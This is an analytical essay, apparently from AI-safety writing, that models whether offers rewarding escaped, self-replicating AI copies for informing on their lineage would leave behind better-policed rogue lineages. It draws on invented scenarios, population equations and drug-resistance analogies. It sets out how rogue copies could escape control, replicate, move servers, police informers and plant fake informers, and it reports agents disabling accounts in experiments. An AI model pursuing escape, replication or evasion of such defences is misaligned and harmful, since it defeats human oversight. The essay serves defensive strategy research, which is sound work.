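# Would Offers to Defect Leave Behind Better-Policed Rogue AI Lineages?

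## What divide-and-rule would mean against copies of a rogue AI

Divide and rule means weakening an opponent by turning its parts against one another. Against AI systems that have escaped human control and copied themselves, it would mean promising a reward, or just safe treatment, to any copy that breaks with the rest. The promise might work, but it might also eliminate the groups whose copies break away easily and spare those whose copies check, watch or punish one another. Defenders would then face fewer opponents, but the remaining ones would be harder to divide.

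Nobody has seen divide-and-rule used against copies of a rogue AI. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today. This section therefore uses an invented case.

Three groups of rogue copies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, run on rented and hijacked servers. A coalition of cloud companies and police forces publicly offers to spare any copy that hands over its group's server addresses and access keys. The coalition will store that copy's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it again later under supervision. In Ash, a copy that has spent weeks alone on a tedious fraud accepts, and its list lets the coalition shut down forty servers overnight. The remaining copies see the losses, guess the cause, and hurry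 to inform while they still have information to trade, and within a week Ash is gone.

A copy in Birch also tries to inform, but Birch's copies read one another's outgoing traffic, and two of them lock the informer out of its accounts after it has sent three addresses. Birch moves, and a month later it occupies servers that Ash used to hold. Cedar's copies never watch one another, but none of them informs because they all want the same thing and the coalition isn't offering anything they want.

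### Lineages, members and offers

Each of these groups is a rogue lineage, a set of AI copies that descend from one ancestor and run outside human control. A member is one running copy. Defection is any act by a member against its lineage's shared project, such as informing on other members or, less visibly, using shared computing power for itself. Biologists call an individual or cell that takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing its share a "cheater". The coalition's promise is a defection offer, and divide-and-rule pressure is the total losses these offers cause across all lineages. Ash was a loose lineage because it lost many members once defection became advantageous, while Birch and Cedar were cohesive.

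Similar proposals already exist. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers compensating an early misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from its developers', for help in making later AIs safe. It treats credible commitment as a fundamental challenge, because the AI has to believe it will receive the compensation. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* describes the general approach as improving an AI's best non-rogue option. A defection offer is narrower and nastier because it asks the AI to inform on copies of itself.

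Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines a rogue deployment as one where the developer's safety measures are absent. It separates internal deployments, inside the developer's own datacentre, from external ones, on hardware that the developer does not control. Offers to defect would matter mainly against external deployments, because defenders have little need of informers when they know which datacentre to switch off.

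External lineages would also differ in what they copy. Some would copy their own weights, which for a large model might fill a terabyte. Others, the subject of *Personality self-replicators*, would copy only the text files that give an agent its instructions and character, around 50 kilobytes in total, and would use a model hosted elsewhere. Their aims could be survival, mischief or money. According to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, Anthropic thinks a swarm of different models with different ways of replicating might be a more realistic worst case than a single model's worm, though some experts object that models are too big to move efficiently. Such a swarm would contain the multiple lineages that a filter needs to select from.

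Members of one lineage start out identical but can come to behave differently. A copy's behavior depends on its instructions, its accumulated notes and memories, and its current task, as well as its weights, which further training can change. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three instances of one model were each told to move the same program's back end into another language. One line of instruction gave each instance a different target language, and none knew at first about the others. With every model Anthropic tried, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling accounts and killing processes.

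But agents in matching circumstances can make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch of code. In repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, the agents all defected at the same time. This matters for Ash because a lineage whose members stay nearly identical might accept or refuse an offer all at once. It would then be wrong to picture a few weak members giving the rest away.

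### Selection inside a lineage and between lineages

Selection makes a trait more common when its carriers leave more descendants. People already exert selection on AI without meaning to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists the choices of developers, consumers and regulators among the forces that determine which models spread. Defection offers would be another such force. Selection can act on members within a lineage and on whole lineages at the same time, and the two effects can oppose each other.

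Suppose two lineages have 100 members each. In both, hoarders use shared computing power to copy themselves, while contributors help find new servers for everyone. The number of copies each contributor leaves in the next round is twice the fraction of its lineage that contributes, and each hoarder leaves 0.2 more. Half the members of the loose lineage hoard, so each contributor leaves 1.0 copies and each hoarder 1.2. Only a tenth of the cohesive lineage hoard, so the figures are 1.8 and 2.0. Now suppose offers to defect remove nine-tenths of the loose lineage and half of the cohesive one, taking hoarders and contributors at the same rate within each lineage.

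| Hoarders among members | Loose lineage | Cohesive lineage | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| After one round of copying | 60 of 110 (54.5%) | 20 of 182 (11.0%) | 80 of 292 (27.4%) |
| After the offers | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 10 of 91 (11.0%) | 16 of 102 (15.7%) |

During the round of copying, the share of hoarders rises within both lineages but falls overall, because the lineage with few hoarders grows much faster. The Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology, separates these two effects, and *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) uses a form of it for AI populations. The new share of hoarders equals their average share among the two lineages' offspring, plus a covariance term. That term is the covariance between a lineage's number of offspring per member and the share of hoarders among those offspring,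 divided by the mean number of offspring. Selection within lineages raises the average from 30 to 32.8 per cent. Selection between lineages, given by the covariance term, lowers the share by 5.4 points, to 27.4 per cent.

The offers then push the share down again, and 91 of the 102 survivors belong to the cohesive lineage. Cadotte compares this to antimicrobial drugs, which clear the susceptible germs and leave resistant strains to seed later infections. But the cohesive lineage has also shrunk, from 182 members to 91. So far the defenders have fewer opponents of both kinds, which is hard to call a failure. They would end up worse off only if something further happened, most likely competitive release, in which resistant survivors grow by using resources that their removed competitors used to hold.

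Hoarders are a convenient example because they leave extra descendants. An informer that goes into the coalition's storage gets its reward but leaves no rogue descendants, so a heritable readiness to inform would die out in every lineage, including Birch. An offer that rewarded informers with computing power and let them keep copying themselves could make that readiness more common.

How accurately the defenders tell aligned instances from self-directed ones also matters. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), where a lineage means all instances that share a heritable policy, people reciprocate towards a share s of the instances that act in an aligned way and a share 1 − s of those that act for themselves. At s = 0.9, people still reciprocate towards one self-directed instance in ten, and at s = 0.5 they favour neither kind. A cohesive lineage that sent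 out fake informers would push s down towards 0.5.

### How the pressure could leave more policing behind

Policing here means anything members do to prevent or punish defection. The quickest way for offers to leave better-policed lineages behind is sorting, in which some existing lineages disappear and others survive. If Ash disappears and Birch survives, no copy in Birch has learned anything. Sorting could finish within a single campaign, but the survivors cannot be better policed than the best-policed lineage was at the start.

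Adaptation is not limited in this way, because new policing traits can arise. Copies inherit them, and the traits spread because the lineages that carry them lose fewer members. *Personality self-replicators* counts a change to an agent's defining files as a mutation. For example, one Birch copy's notes might gain a line about checking a sibling's signature before sharing a key, and after months of losses, only copies with that line might remain. This takes generations, and the copying must be faithful enough to preserve the line.

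Deliberate adoption of policing doesn't require losses or generations, because members can start once they foresee or notice the threat. They could begin on the day the coalition publishes its offer, and an unrelated lineage could adopt the same rules by reading them. Defenders therefore face a tradeoff, since a public promise with named guarantors and a record of payment is easier for a wary AI to believe, but every rogue lineage can read it. But a lineage with that much foresight might have started policing anyway to deal with its hoarders, in which case the offers would not be the cause.

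### Policing and shared goals

Policing can mean verifying, monitoring or punishing, and each fails in a different way. Verifying means checking who a member is or what it wants, for instance by demanding a cryptographic signature before handing over a key. This keeps out impostors sent by the defenders but does little about a genuine member that later changes its mind. Monitoring can catch that member if the others read its traffic in time, but it uses computing power constantly, even when no one defects. Punishment, such as revoking a member's access or deleting it, deters only members that mind the loss. A defection offer partly insures the informer against punishment, because the coalition promises to keep it safe.

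Cedar does none of this. Its members stay together because they share goals. Biologists would measure this similarity as relatedness (r), which is how much more alike two group members are in a heritable trait than two random members of the population. Perfect copies in a mixed population have r = 1. Birch and Cedar look the same from outside because hardly any members of either inform. But Cedar spends no resources on guards, so it may grow faster. It is also more exposed to a planted impostor, who could do great damage. If offers mostly spare lineages like Cedar, the survivors will be cohesive but scarcely policed.

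A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggested that developers could vary the training data and its order, so that successive generations of misaligned AI are less likely to share goals. That might divide one generation from the next, but copies of a single model would still start out alike.

### The backfire claim as a chain

The pressure backfires if it leaves defenders worse off than they would have been without it. Sorting can make it backfire only if five things are true.

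1. Lineages differ in cohesion. If all of them are like Ash, the offers work, and if all are like Birch, the offers achieve little and filter nothing.
2. Copies inherit the difference. A lineage that held together by luck, or because the offer never reached it, has nothing to pass on.
3. Cohesive lineages survive the offers, along with whatever else the defenders are doing at the time, such as raiding servers and freezing accounts.
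4. The survivors regrow. This depends on whether the removed lineages leave anything behind that the survivors can take, and on how fast defenders close it off.
5. The regrown lineages are more dangerous than those that the offers removed. This is less obvious than it sounds. A lineage that spends a third of its computing power on watching itself may be very hard to break up and still do less harm.

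Adaptation relaxes the first premise because variation can arise along the way. Deliberate adoption can bypass the first two premises, so it needs separate treatment. Finding that rogue copies inherit too little for selection to work on would not rule it out.

### What indirect evidence can settle

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. This is the nearest real event, but it did not test defection offers, and all the evidence on the premises comes from elsewhere.

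Mathematical models can show which premises are sufficient and how strong the pressure must be, as the hoarders example above does on a small scale, but they cannot show whether real lineages would meet those conditions. Insect colonies and animal bodies have suppressed cheaters over very long periods, so they provide evidence about where policing lasts, but their policing evolved without foresight and not in response to an offer. Laboratory evolution comes closer to a fair test because an experimenter can put the same pressure on many populations and compare them with untreated ones. However, microbes cannot read an announcement, and their response is not evidence about deliberate adoption of policing. The same limits apply to the targets of pest and disease control, though those campaigns do show how survivors respond at full scale outside the laboratory.

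Cartels and clandestine groups understand the offers governments make to informers and plan around them. But their members are not copies of one another. The groups that police themselves best may also be the ones investigators never find, which would skew the record.

Present AI agents are the closest match in kind to copies of a rogue AI, but their behaviour changes between models and experiments on them are short. Anthropic's contest between three instances ran for four hours, with 120 episodes for each model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

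## A model of how defection offers sort lineages

A model of the Ash and Birch story needs only two kinds of member and four numbers. Some members belong to loose lineages like Ash, and the others to policed lineages like Birch. All the numbers here for AI lineages are invented.

### Two types facing the same offers

In each period, which could be a day or a month, members copy themselves and then the defenders' offers take effect. Copying multiplies the membership of loose lineages by 1.5 but that of policed lineages by only 1.35, because policing uses computing power. The offers then remove 40 per cent of loose members and 10 per cent of policed members. Each period therefore multiplies loose membership by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.90 and policed membership by 1.35 × 0.9 = 1.215.

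Suppose that only 10 of the first 1,000 members are policed.

| Period | Loose members | Policed members | Policed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 10 | 345 | 70 | 17% |
| 20 | 120 | 491 | 80% |
| 24 | 79 | 1,071 | 93% |

A defender who watched only the total membership would be pleased for a long time. The total falls until period 13, when about 377 members remain, and doesn't pass 1,000 again until period 24.

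### The break-even point

Much weaker offers would also favour policing. Let d be the share of loose members that the offers remove in each period, and suppose that policed lineages always lose a quarter of that share, as they do above. The policed share rises whenever

1.35 × (1 − d/4) > 1.5 × (1 − d).

Multiplying out gives 1.1625d > 0.15, so policed lineages grow faster than loose ones when the loose ones lose more than about 13 per cent of their members per period, and more slowly below that. In general, the break-even value of d is c / (1 − k(1 − c)), where c is the proportion of growth lost to policing (here 0.1) and k is the policed type's losses as a fraction of the loose type's (here 0.25).

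Loose lineages shrink only when 1.5 × (1 − d) falls below 1, which requires losses of more than a third. Offers that remove between 13 and 33 per cent therefore shift the population towards policing lineages while both types are still growing. *Stochastic bacterial population dynamics restrict the establishment of antibiotic resistance* reports a similar gap in competition experiments with bacteria, where a sensitive strain lost its advantage over a resistant one at between 1/32 and 1/16 of the streptomycin concentration needed to stop the sensitive strain growing.

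With these numbers, offers alone can't shrink the policed type, however strong they are. Even if every loose member accepted, policed lineages would lose only a quarter of their members and would still grow by a factor of 1.35 × 0.75 = 1.0125. Whether the policed type grows is a separate question from whether it grows faster than the loose type. *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* draws the same distinction for infections, where a resistant strain grows inside a patient if its absolute growth rate is positive, whatever its fitness relative to the sensitive strain.

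### With the offers and without them

Judging whether the offers backfire requires a baseline without them. Suppose first that nothing limits growth. After 20 periods without offers, there would be about 3.3 million loose members and 4,000 policed ones, compared with 120 and 491 with offers. Most of the members that remain under the offers are policed, but the defenders are still much better off, since they face fewer members of even the policed type. Sorting can't backfire here, because the offers slow the growth of both types and neither gains from the other's losses.

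If rogue copies can get only enough computing resources for 1,000 members, the starting population is already at the ceiling. Whenever copying takes the total above it, both types shrink in proportion. Without offers, the loose members slowly crowd out the policed ones, and only about one policed member is left after 20 periods. With offers, the numbers follow the table until period 24, when the population reaches the ceiling again, and by period 30 about 988 of the 1,000 members are policed.

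This is competitive release, which de Roode, Culleton and colleagues observed in mice infected with both a drug-resistant and a drug-sensitive strain of malaria (*Competitive release of drug resistance following drug treatment*, 2004). In untreated mice, the sensitive strain suppressed the resistant one. Treatment let the resistant strain take the sensitive strain's place and infect mosquitoes as well as it would have without a competitor.

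It is uncertain how close rogue AIs would come to a ceiling. METR (2024), which tests what AI systems can do, saw no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers. If that is right, a young population would have plenty of room to grow, so the first baseline would fit it better. The second would fit an old, crowded population, or one whose members all depend on the same few sources of stolen computing power.

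### When the offers would backfire

Counting members isn't enough if the two types differ in how much harm they do. Let one policed member do h times the harm of a loose one. Write L and P for the numbers of loose and policed members without offers, and L′ and P′ for the numbers with them. The offers have backfired if

h × (P′ − P) > L − L′,

that is, if the additional policed members do more harm than the missing loose members would have done. With unlimited growth P′ is always smaller than P, so the condition never holds. Under the ceiling it holds at period 20 if a policed member does more than about 1.8 times the harm of a loose one. By period 30 any value of h above 1 is enough. If the defenders add up the harm over the first 40 periods, the figure is about 1.5, because the offers gave them more than 20 periods with fewer rogue copies around.

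Since policing takes effort away from fraud, h could be below 1. But members that can trust one another could attempt larger operations, and they would be harder to infiltrate. The defenders have also made their offer less effective by using it. It once removed 40 per cent of members per period and now removes 10 per cent. Doctors face the same loss when a drug stops working, and *The Evolution of Drug Resistance and the Curious Orthodoxy of Aggressive Chemotherapy* (Read, Day and Huijben, 2011) treats a drug's useful lifespan as something to manage alongside the patient's health.

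Defenders could also prevent much of the release by seizing or patching every server as it became vacant. The ceiling would then fall with the population, to about 377 members. The remaining members would still end up policed, but the offers would leave the defenders worse off in the long run only if each of those members did more than 2.6 times the harm of a loose one.

### What policing costs

The result above depends heavily on policing being cheap.

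| Growth lost to policing | Growth factor before offers | Loose losses at which policing breaks even | Policed members after 20 periods of the original offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 13% | 491 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 25% | 47 |
| One third | 1.00 | 40% | 1 |

If policing reduces growth by a third, the two types shrink at the same rate, so the offers do not sort them. The claim that offers can never shrink the policed type holds only narrowly, because it fails once policing reduces growth by more than a ninth.

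Lineages like Cedar, held together by shared goals, have no policing burden, so c is zero for them. If they grow by 1.5 and lose 10 per cent to the offers, their net factor is 1.35. One such member at the start would have about 404 descendants after 20 periods, not far short of the 491 from ten policed members, and would overtake them in period 22. The break-even formula gives zero for Cedar, so even the weakest offers would favour it over Ash.

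### Informers and raids

So far the model has assumed that an informer removes only itself, which understates the effect of the offers. Ash collapsed because one copy's list exposed forty servers. To shrink the policed type through offers alone, defenders have to remove about 26 per cent of it per period, because 1 − 1/1.35 = 0.26. If 10 per cent of policed members defect, each must therefore expose about 1.6 others that the defenders then catch. The Birch informer gave three addresses, which would have been enough if the coalition had acted before Birch moved.

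Such information removes loose members even faster, so it can greatly shrink the total without reducing the policed share much. The most useful informers might be loose members that know something about a policed rival. Policing inside Birch doesn't stop a copy in Ash from trading away Birch's addresses. That source disappears as the loose lineages do, which is a reason to collect everything they know about other lineages early.

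Raids that hit both types equally don't sort lineages. Raids that removed 18 per cent of members per period, added to the original offers, would be just enough to put the policed type into decline. The medical equivalent is combination therapy, which uses drugs with unrelated modes of action. Read and colleagues repeat the World Health Organization's calculation that if one parasite in 10¹² becomes resistant to one drug by chance, only one in 10²⁴ becomes resistant to two independent drugs. A policed lineage facing both offers and raids would likewise need two defences, but these might not be independent, because a lineage that monitors its members may also notice a raid sooner.

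### Strong offers and weak ones

Defenders could concentrate their effort or spread it out. Suppose that, under the ceiling of 1,000, one campaign removes 80 per cent of loose members in each of 5 periods and another removes 20 per cent in each of 20 periods. Policed members are again removed at a quarter of the rate.

The strong campaign leaves about 17 members, 15 of them policed. If the defenders then stop, the survivors grow back to the ceiling by period 18, with about 61 per cent of them policed. After that, policing becomes a disadvantage again, and loose members are back in the majority by period 23. The weak campaign never brings the total below the ceiling, because loose lineages regrow faster than it removes them, but it raises the policed share only from 1 to about 4 per cent. An intermediate campaign can be the worst of all. Removing 30 per cent of loose members for 20 periods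 leaves the population still at the ceiling, with a quarter of its members policed.

Doctors have argued about the same choice for over a century. The traditional advice is to treat an infection with a high dose, because dead microbes can't mutate. Read and colleagues accept that a high dose reduces the number of new resistant mutants, but object that it also gives any resistant microbe already present the greatest possible advantage. In an infection split equally between two strains, clearing one can double the other's reproduction. If the resistant strain makes up less than 1 per cent, clearing the rest could raise its transmission more than a hundredfold. They also doubt that treatment can start early enough to prevent resistant mutants, because a malaria patient may carry 10¹² parasites when treatment begins, enough for every single-letter mutation to have occurred already. They recommend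 imposing no more selection than the patient's health requires.

Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013), in *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, tested the argument in mice. They gave each mouse a mixed malaria infection. The ratio of resistant to sensitive parasites was about ten to a million in the first experiment and ten to a billion in the second. Some mice received a single dose of the drug pyrimethamine, at full or half strength, and others received the full dose daily for five or seven days. Resistant parasites barely grew in untreated mice. The long course raised the resistant parasites' estimated chance of infecting a mosquito 162-fold compared with light treatment, and the mice were no healthier for it. This is strong evidence that release happens when resistance is already present and competition is intense, but the experiment used only one parasite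 and one drug, and the researchers introduced the resistant parasites themselves.

Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, expressed the two effects in an equation. The probability that resistance emerges in a patient is roughly 1 − e^(−H), where the hazard H is the sum of two parts. The first is the rate at which mutants appear during treatment multiplied by each one's chance of escaping early extinction, added up over the whole course. The second comes from resistant microbes present at the start. A higher dose lowers the rate of new mutants but raises every resistant microbe's chance of escape, because it clears away competitors. The hazard is low when there is hardly any drug, peaks at intermediate doses, and falls to zero at doses so extreme that they stop even the resistant strain. The best dose is therefore either the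 smallest that works or the largest the patient can tolerate, depending on whether the largest tolerable dose affects the resistant strain.

In the invented example, even the largest possible offer draws away only a quarter of the policed members, which isn't enough to reduce their numbers. This is Day and Read's unfavourable case, where the strongest usable dose has little effect on the resistant strain.

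### The replies

Ankomah and Levin challenged the case for lighter treatment with a model in which high doses did best. Day and Read answer that the model counted resistance as emerging as soon as one resistant microbe appeared, whereas a patient is in danger only when resistant microbes become numerous. In their own simulations, high doses produced few but very large outbreaks of resistance, while low doses produced more outbreaks, mostly too small to matter.

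*How competition governs whether moderate or aggressive treatment minimizes antibiotic resistance* (Colijn and Cohen, 2015) took a model that had favoured aggressive treatment and ran it with 60,000 random sets of parameter values. Either moderate or aggressive treatment could come out better, and small changes in several values at once could switch the result. The result depended on effective competition, the net benefit that one strain gets when the other declines. Sensitive bacteria hold resistant ones back by using up resources, but they also produce new resistant bacteria by mutation. Moderate treatment did better when the resistant strain was vigorous or already present, while aggressive treatment did better when the resistant strain was weak and depended on the sensitive strain to produce new resistant bacteria.

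How defection offers sort rogue lineages depends on whether loose and policed lineages compete for the same servers, and on whether policed lineages already exist or would have to arise from loose ones. Defenders could try to find out both. Competition can be weaker than it looks. In the malaria model of *Within-host competition can delay evolution of drug resistance in malaria*, resistant parasites gained less than one parasite per microlitre of blood from the loss of their competitors in 77 per cent of treated mixed infections where transmission was low, and in 97 per cent where it was high. In a small minority of infections, they gained more than a hundred. Policed AI lineages might likewise gain little on average from the removal of loose ones, with most of the danger in a few crowded places.

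### Leaving some competitors in place

If competition holds resistance back, a doctor might deliberately spare some sensitive cells. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, compare removing all of them with containment, which uses just enough drug to keep the total at the highest level the patient can bear. Call that level P_max. Let ε be the fraction of sensitive offspring that become resistant and δ the strength of competition. If resistance costs nothing, the benefit of sparing sensitive cells equals the harm when the number of resistant cells is

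R = ε × (1 − δP_max) / δ.

Containment delays failure for longer above that number, and may do better or worse below it. If crowding at P_max halves the replication rate, for example, the threshold is ε × P_max. With one mutation per million offspring, containment would then delay failure for longer once more than one cell in a million was resistant. Hansen and colleagues also found that, contrary to the usual assumption, a resistant strain's slower replication raises the threshold and so weakens the case for containment.

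A test with the gut bacterium *E. coli* supported the part about competition. Hansen, Karslake and colleagues (2020), in *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria*, put the same small number of resistant cells in two vials, then added sensitive cells to one until its population reached a fixed ceiling. A computer adjusted the drug to hold the mixed vial at the ceiling and gave the other vial identical doses. Resistant cells alone exceeded the ceiling in 6 to 9 hours, while almost all the mixed populations stayed below it for the full run of 18 hours or more. When the experimenters halved the ceiling, the sensitive cells made no difference because competition had become too weak.

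Containment of rogue AI would mean leaving loose lineages running so that they crowd out policed ones. This works in the model, where ten policed members dwindle to one if the defenders do nothing. But about 1,000 rogue copies would keep running indefinitely, and according to the 2017 analysis, rapid clearance is the only acceptable aim when a patient can't tolerate any burden. A few hundred copies scattered over the world's servers would probably not compete much anyway. Containment looks like a poor plan for defenders, although the reasoning behind it explains why weak, open-ended offers would be a mistake.

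There is little field evidence for any of these strategies. Huijben, Boampong and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from oncology*, know of only one large field study of resistance management for mosquito insecticides. In that study, which ran for three years in Mexico, neither rotating insecticides nor varying them by area did much better than using one alone. A comparison of antibiotic rotation with mixed use in seven European intensive care units found no difference in resistance. Farmers have had more success by combining high doses with refuges, areas left untreated so that susceptible pests survive. Resistance came late or not at all where they did this and quickly where they didn't, but nobody has run a randomised trial over several years. In cancer, pilot studies suggest that adjusting the dose to the tumour's growth can slow resistance.

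### Extinction or rescue

The fall to 377 members and the recovery are an example of evolutionary rescue, in which a population heading for extinction adapts in time to survive. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, derive this U-shaped curve for populations that survive a sudden change, and distinguish rescue by variants that already existed from rescue by new mutations. Although conservationists hope for rescue and doctors want to prevent it, Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Evolutionary rescue* that both are asking whether the population will die out before it adapts.

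The model so far leaves out luck, which matters when a type is rare. Suppose the number of copies a policed member leaves after each period varies at random around the average of 1.215, following a Poisson distribution. A single policed member has about one chance in three of founding a lineage that lasts. With ten at the start, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98 per cent. If the defenders could keep up the stronger offers, which take 80 per cent of loose and 20 per cent of policed members, the average would be 1.08 and the chance would fall to 79 per cent. These figures treat members as independent, but a single raid could remove all ten if they were on one rented server.

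When no policed lineage exists yet, stronger offers are far better at preventing one from taking hold. Suppose there are 1,000 loose members, and one new copy in 10,000 happens to acquire policing that it can pass on. Under the original offers, the loose members make about 5,000 further copies before they die out, and the chance that a policed lineage takes hold is roughly one in seven. Under the stronger offers, they make only about 700, and the chance is about one in a hundred. Limiting the number of new mutants is the traditional argument for aggressive drug treatment, and it is why Read and colleagues make an exception for HIV, which mutates so quickly that new mutants are a major threat to the patient.

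Places the offers don't reach could help a lineage survive. Balstad and Baskett (2026), in *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, modelled hosts threatened by a new disease and found that protecting some of them could make rescue more likely, even though it may slow selection. They were looking for ways to save the population, but for defenders such protection would be a problem, since a few servers in a country that ignores the coalition could keep a lineage going long enough for policing to appear.

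All of this assumes that policing appears at the same rate whatever the defenders do. Some drugs may increase the rate of mutation, and *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment* (Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues, 2021) shows that the chance of a cure is then highest at an intermediate dose. Deliberate adoption would have a similar effect if more generous or more widely advertised offers led more lineages to start policing. A rate of one new copy in 10,000 would then be far too low, and strong offers could lose their advantage over moderate ones.

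## When near-identical copies gain by policing one another

The model of Ash and Birch took policing as given. Some lineages already had it, or a copy acquired it by accident at a fixed rate, whether or not a member gained by policing its siblings. Evolutionary biologists have a theory about when members do gain, and its surprising main result is that policing spreads most easily among members that have little in common. Copies of one AI have almost everything in common, so they might cooperate without any policing, at least until something divides them.

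In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (1995) considered a puzzle about the first cells. Small replicating molecules must have formed cooperative groups, yet a parasite that took a group's benefits without contributing should have outgrown the rest. Frank proposed that members might spend some of their resources on suppressing competition within the group.

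### From self-restraint to policing

In his model, a member's fitness w, which measures how many descendants it leaves, is

w = (a − c·a_i + (1 − a)·z_i/z) × (1 − (1 − a)·z).

Here z_i is how selfishly a member competes, a_i is how much effort it puts into policing, and z and a are the group averages. If the members are rogue copies competing for their lineage's computing power, the first bracket is one copy's share of that power. Policing protects a fraction a, which the copies share equally, and they divide the rest in proportion to how selfishly they compete. Each copy also gives up c·a_i to police, where c is the amount given up per unit of effort. The second bracket is what the whole group produces, which falls with any selfishness that policing fails to suppress.

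Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, derives the two main results in steps. Without policing, the formula shrinks to (z_i/z) × (1 − z), so a greedier member gets a larger share of a smaller total. How much smaller depends on relatedness, r, which in this model is a slope. If a member is more selfish than the population average by a small amount x, its group is on average more selfish by rx. The member's share then grows by (1 − r)x/z while the group's output falls by rx. Selfishness settles where the gain and the loss cancel:

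(1 − r)(1 − z)/z = r, which gives z = 1 − r.

Every member then has a fitness of r.

Now let one rare member spend a small amount δ on policing. Its relatives tend to do the same, so the average in its group is rδ. Putting these values into the formula gives the member a fitness of

r × (1 − cδ) × (1 + (1 − r)δ).

For small δ, this is more than r only if 1 − r > c, so policing spreads only if r < 1 − c. If c is 0.1, relatedness has to be below 0.90.

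| Relatedness | Selfishness without policing | Fitness without policing | Fitness of a rare member with δ = 0.1 | Fitness if everyone polices fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.945 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.808 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.318 | 0.90 |

The policing member does worse than non-policing members at r = 0.95 but better at r = 0.80. The last column helps explain why. A fully policed group has a fitness of 1 − c however closely its members are related, and close relatives already do better than that by restraining themselves.

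Once policing starts to spread, selection pushes it towards complete suppression. The members' underlying selfishness also grows, towards (1 − r)/(r(1 − c)), because grabbing carries no direct penalty in this version and policing suppresses most of it. At r = 0.80, selfishness rises from 0.20 to about 0.28. Frank compares such a group to a deep-water fish, whose internal pressure bursts it at the surface. If defenders could disable all of a lineage's policing at once, its output at r = 0.80 would drop to 0.72, below the 0.80 it had before policing began. At r = 0.50, the group would produce nothing. The effect would be weaker if grabbing carried a direct penalty, since selfishness then tends to fall again once policing is strong.

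### Copies that stay alike and copies that drift apart

When r is close to 1, the model predicts a lineage like Cedar, whose copies never watch one another. No copy can get ahead of siblings that behave exactly as it does, so restraint is enough without monitoring. A defender who found no monitoring inside a lineage therefore couldn't conclude that it would be easy to divide.

But suppose the coalition makes its offers privately, so that some copies remember a bargain and others don't. If the copies pass those differences on, and r within the lineage falls from 0.95 to 0.80, selection will favour more hoarding and then policing to control it. It won't favour more informing, because informers in the coalition's storage leave no rogue descendants.

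There is also a delay, and it matters which change comes first. Hold selfishness at some level z, whatever caused it. In the same formula, a rare policing member gains if

r × z > c × (1 − z).

With r = 0.80 and c = 0.1, this requires selfishness above about 0.11. A lineage that has just diverged still has its old selfishness level of 0.05, so for a while it is divided and unpoliced. Defenders should apply the most pressure during that period.

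The inequality also shows that, at a given level of selfishness, higher relatedness helps policing, because more of the benefit goes to other members that police. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, reached the same conclusion with genetic models of half and full siblings. Selection within groups opposed costly policing, while selection between groups favoured it, and did so more strongly when relatedness was higher. Low relatedness promotes policing only indirectly, by letting competition get worse.

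This is a concern for AI copies because a good enough offer could suddenly raise defection among copies that remain almost identical, without selfishness having to evolve. At r = 0.95, policing becomes beneficial once selfishness exceeds about 0.095, so an offer that doubled selfishness from 0.05 to 0.10 would be enough. Informing counts as selfishness too, because the inequality depends only on the damage to the group. The model therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that near-identical copies don't need policing than to the claim that they won't develop it when someone pays them to defect.

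### What relatedness could mean for copies of an AI

Biologists usually trace r to shared ancestry, but the mathematics doesn't require that. Frank (2009), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, treats r as a correlation between a member's behaviour and its group's, whatever the cause. Members might inherit similar behaviour, choose similar partners, or act alike because of some outside force. For AI copies, r could refer to shared weights, correlated decisions or shared goals, and copies can have one of these without the others.

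Shared weights are the easiest similarity to check and probably the least informative. If every rogue lineage ran the same model, the weights couldn't explain why members of the same lineage were more alike than members of different ones. That extra similarity would have to come from instructions, notes or later training.

Correlated decisions are closest to what r measures, but they don't guarantee loyalty. The agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma all defected at the same time. Correlation restrains evolving members because a greedy type keeps ending up among other greedy types. It may not restrain a copy that deliberates. The copy might reason that if it informs, its siblings will too, and so hold back, or it might treat their choices as settled and take the reward.

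Frank separates r from v, which is how much a member values another's success. The same rule applies to both, with a sacrifice spreading if r (or v) times the benefit exceeds the loss, but he warns that this similarity is misleading. Two copies that both want a particular company to fail have a high v, because either one's success serves the other's goal. If each copy instead wants to keep itself running, their goals are worded the same, but v could be zero. Cedar needs the first kind of shared goal. Copying an AI that cares mainly about its own survival would produce many rivals with identical weights.

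Members can also be alike in one trait and not in another. With separate correlations r_z for selfishness and r_a for policing, Frank's later version favours some policing if

r_a × (1 − r_z) > c × r_z.

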